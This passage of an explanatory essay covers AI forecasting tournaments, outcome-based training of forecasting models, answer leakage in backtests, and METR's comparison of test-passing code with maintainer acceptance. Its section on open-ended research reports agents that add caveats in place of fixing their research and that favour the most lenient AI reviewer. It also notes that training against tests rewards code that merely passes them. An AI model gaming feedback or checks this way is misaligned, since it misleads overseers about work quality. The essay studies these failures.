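| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
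| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | No |

The bots fell further behind for much of this period, then nearly caught up within a year. In the summer 2026 season, four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.1, far worse than the team of ten, so adding more bots did not make up for their lower accuracy.

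The bots have probably improved partly because models can learn from the written record how often similar events have happened. They can also do far more research on each question. Telling the Future describes Preseen's agent reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and checking Vatican newsletters for another. It says an AI can do a week of the writer's research in half an hour, which the writer thinks makes up for the AI's weaker judgement. If so, agents may be catching up because they look up more facts, which wouldn't show that they have learned more from experience than people have.

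Starting afresh also helps in forecasting, just as it lets a company retest a hiring agent on an old application. According to the Hindustan Times, forecasting companies can wipe a bot's memory, give it only the information available on a past date, and ask the same question again with different instructions.

### Training on real outcomes

Developers can also train a model on past questions. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a fairly small model, with 14 billion parameters, on 10,000 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, and later added 100,000 questions generated by a program. For each question, the model read news headlines from before a chosen date and gave a probability, which the training program then scored against the real outcome. The model saw the questions in date order, and only once each,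 because repeating them would have let it memorise the answers.

The researchers tested it on 1,265 later questions. The last column shows calibration error, which measures how far a forecaster's probabilities are from how often the events happen. For example, if only 65% of the events given an 80% chance happen, the error for that group is 0.15.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
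| The model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI's o1, a much larger model | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| The model after training, combining seven forecasts | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| The Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Training on outcomes clearly helped, though the model remained well behind the market. In the lens model studies, by contrast, outcome feedback did little to help people. One likely reason is that training combines thousands of outcomes and changes the model only slightly for each, whereas people tend to overreact to single cases.

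Training with standard GRPO made the model overconfident, because it divides each score's distance from the group average by the spread of scores in the group. Suppose an event has a 90% chance, and the model forecasts 100% once and 90% once. If the event happens, the 100% forecast scores better by 0.01. If it doesn't, that forecast scores worse by 0.19, which is enough to make the 90% forecast better on average. But in a group of two, dividing by the spread makes every gap between the two scores the same size, so training favours the 100% forecast, which scores better nine times out of ten. With standard GRPO, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, compared with 7.9% without the division.

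Later work has extended the method. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) reports that training on outcomes improved a larger model's Brier score by 27% and halved its calibration error. The trained model then did better than a model from the same family with seven times as many parameters. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes training agents on a continuing stream of live questions. This avoids the problems of replaying past events, but the agent has to wait for the answers.

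In most earlier studies, the model read information that somebody else had chosen. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to do its own searching. They used 2,113 past Polymarket questions for training and 265 for testing, all with outcomes about which traders were still fairly uncertain. The agent could not see the market price. Training cut its calibration error from 0.185 to 0.128 and its searches from 3.8 to 2.25 per question.

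Afifi and colleagues' trained agent had a Brier score of 0.254 on 265 questions, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.256. Lower scores are better, and both are slightly worse than the 0.25 that anyone would get by answering 50% every time. The market scored 0.189. Afifi and colleagues emphasise that their agent finished ahead of every leading model they tested, but its lead over Claude is tiny for 265 questions. The agent had become better calibrated, but its research gave it no useful advantage over answering 50% every time on these questions.

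Agents may still be able to forecast without a market price, because the filter that kept later information from the agent may also have removed much of what it needed. For example, when the agent had to predict whether Donald Trump would hold a diplomatic meeting with Iran by 30 June 2026, the filter rejected pages it tried to open, and one of its searches returned only an article about the 2024 US election. Still, FRI's baseline models also did little better than guessing on market questions until they saw what other people thought.

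These studies suggest that agents can make good use of outcomes, but low-feedback domains supply few outcomes to learn from. Prediction markets provide thousands of questions with definite, dated answers. A company that each year learns how ten new employees performed could not train a hiring agent this way.

### How the answers leak into old questions

Testing a model's forecasts on past events is fair only if the model has no access to the outcomes. The outcomes may already be in its training data. A search may also reveal them by returning an article with the wrong date or an old page that has since been updated.

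The way questions are selected for a forecasting test can reveal their answers. Suppose the question in January is whether a minister will resign by December. It closes early if she resigns, but otherwise stays open until December. A researcher who collects closed questions of this kind in June will find only those where the minister resigned, so a model could score very well by always predicting a resignation. Turtel and colleagues avoided this in their 2025 test by using only questions originally due to close before they collected the data. They also had another model look for news that nobody should have known at the time of the forecast.

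Even a small leak can matter because forecasters' scores differ so little. Suppose a model would have a Brier score of 0.20 without leaks, but it finds the answer to one question in ten and scores about 0 on those. Its average falls to 0.18, an improvement larger than the gap between Turtel's trained model and o1.

*AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, describes a system that scored 0.108 on past ForecastBench questions, compared with 0.111 for the median superforecaster (lower is better). The system could have gained that lead by finding leaked answers to fewer than 3% of the questions. Its developers found leaks in 1.65% of its search results, but an agent may read many results for each question, so the share of affected questions could be higher. ForecastBench and Metaculus largely avoid this problem by asking about future events.

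### Questions that few people can score

All these forecasts concern events that people can check, usually within a year. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Astral Codex Ten, November 2026), based on conversations with FRI researchers, asks how well AI forecasting works on other kinds of question.

One kind of forecasting question is conditional, such as how much more or less likely a stock market crash would become if a certain party won an election. If the party loses, nobody can score the forecast. About a year earlier, FRI had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The researchers thought that by late 2026 the systems were probably still worse than top superforecasters. This is the best sign in forecasting that agents fall further behind people when there is less feedback. But the comparison with superforecasters is only an impression,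 and the earlier systems may have done worse because they misunderstood the questions.

Questions about causes are harder still, because nobody can rerun an election with a different winner. FRI is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what follows. This could show whether an agent can tell causes from coincidences, although Freeciv has far fewer causes than an economy.

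AI progress is a different kind of exception, since outcomes arrive quickly but good forecasters keep underestimating it. In summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, famous open questions in mathematics, that year. Astral Codex Ten counts this forecast among the failures. Successful forecasters may underestimate AI because they usually start from how often something has happened before, which works badly when a field is changing fast. AI systems that learned this habit from people would make the same mistake. A run of related errors could also be bad luck.

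Nobody has good evidence about how well AI systems forecast decades ahead. The evidence about people is also thin, so we can't yet say whether AI systems or people are better at it.

### Research with no score to improve

AI research offers a closer comparison between work with and without feedback, because only some of its tasks have a fixed score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) cite several projects in which agents beat expert results on a measurable target, such as how quickly a small model trains. They then tested agents on questions without such a target.

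Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a certain kind of model has changed. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, and further credit for experiments. It could search the web but could not find the original paper. Researchers who wrote the original paper then reviewed the agent's version.

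The agents did all the engineering, running hundreds of experiments and fixing nearly every technical problem themselves. Yet the reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The reviewers liked the literature reviews and said the agents' first ideas resembled their own. They objected to the choice of data and experiments, the lack of an original contribution, and conclusions that went far beyond the evidence.

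The two agents tended to drop good ideas too soon. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few ways to detect changed data, and when they failed, it wrote a paper arguing that the model's internal signals gave no advantage. Both left more than half their model budget unspent.

The agents repeatedly sent drafts to a separate AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance and raised many of the same objections as the human reviewers. But the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims when they needed to change the research. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient of the outside AI reviewing tools. Serious objections appeared in long lists with minor ones, and the agents treated them as about equally important.

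Each of the four differences could have played a part. The written record probably helped with the literature reviews and first ideas, much as it helps models predict the results of experiments. Feedback from models identified real faults, but how well they can judge quality is unclear, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would also have been right. An agent that starts afresh has never spent months on a project that failed, so it may not know when to give up on an idea. Running many copies might have produced a better paper, but somebody would still have had to recognise that it was better.

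Other explanations are just as plausible. Developers may have trained the model mostly on shorter tasks with clear scores, and the agents were also poor at judging time and following instructions. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software and saw nearly all the same failures, so a fault in one model or one piece of agent software is less likely to be the whole explanation.

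The sample is only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were reading. The study also had no human comparison on equal terms, since the original authors had worked for months. A good researcher with six days might also have written a paper worth rejecting. Kirgis and colleagues therefore show that these agents did much worse without a score than agents do with one, but not how much worse people would have done without one.

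Before the experiment, 12 of the collaborators predicted the results. Their median estimate was a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance, which was reasonable. But nine of the 11 who answered a question about engineering wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

### A lower level or a slower rate

Agents can be worse at untidy work than at tidy work in two ways, with very different consequences. They may do worse at any given time but improve just as fast, or they may also improve more slowly. In a made-up example, agents pass more of a project's automatic tests each year, but the people who run the project always accept less of the agents' work than passes the tests.

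| Year | Work that passes the tests | Accepted, same rate of progress | Accepted, slower progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 16% | 16% |
| 2 | 60% | 36% | 26% |
| 3 | 80% | 56% | 36% |

Acceptance stays about 14 months behind the test results if both improve at the same rate, and falls further behind if acceptance improves more slowly. Patel and Reed's arguments give reason to expect a growing delay, unless agents learn on the job or get much more practice outside AI companies.

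METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, rated tasks on 16 features that make work messy in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025). These features include having no supplied way to check an answer and allowing mistakes that nobody can undo. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of similar length, but their success rates rose at about the same pace on both.

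This is evidence against a strict limit, but it covers a narrow range, since none of the tasks scored above 8 out of 16 for messiness. Kwa and colleagues warn that progress on their tests might not carry over to real tasks, which rarely have automatic scoring and often involve other people or changing conditions. A messy task can also be hard for reasons unrelated to feedback, such as needing to coordinate with others in real time.

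A second study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), compares automatic scores with people's judgements. Four software maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 code changes written by AI models. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. Reed used this kind of evidence to argue that automatic grading misleads developers.

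Maintainers don't always agree with one another, so METR also gave them human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. They accepted only 68% of these. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were about 24 percentage points lower than the automatic ones. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

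The evidence on the rate of improvement is much weaker. The maintainers' scores rose more slowly than the automatic scores, by 9.6 percentage points a year, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that were the best available when released, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In one of the three projects, the maintainers' scores rose faster. These results are compatible with a delay that grows, stays the same or shrinks.

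Training against automatic tests could explain part of the lower level, because it rewards code that passes the tests, whether or not other people can easily maintain it. Starting each task with no memory of earlier work could explain another part, since the maintainers rejected some changes for breaking project conventions that a regular contributor would have learned from earlier reviews. But the agents had only one attempt and no feedback from the maintainers, whereas human programmers usually revise their work. METR thinks better instructions might fix many of the problems, so the study doesn't show that agents can't meet the maintainers' standards.

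Automatic tests can also reject valid solutions. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that this can happen when a test is written to check one particular solution. In METR's small check, maintainers found a wrongly rejected solution for only one of 27 problems.

The newest model in METR's comparison was Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, so the figures may understate how well current agents perform. Anthropic's models had been improving in code quality, the mildest of the maintainers' reasons for rejection. But maintainers approve code before it has been in use for long, so neither the tests nor the reviews in this study would catch an accepted change that makes the project harder to maintain two years later.
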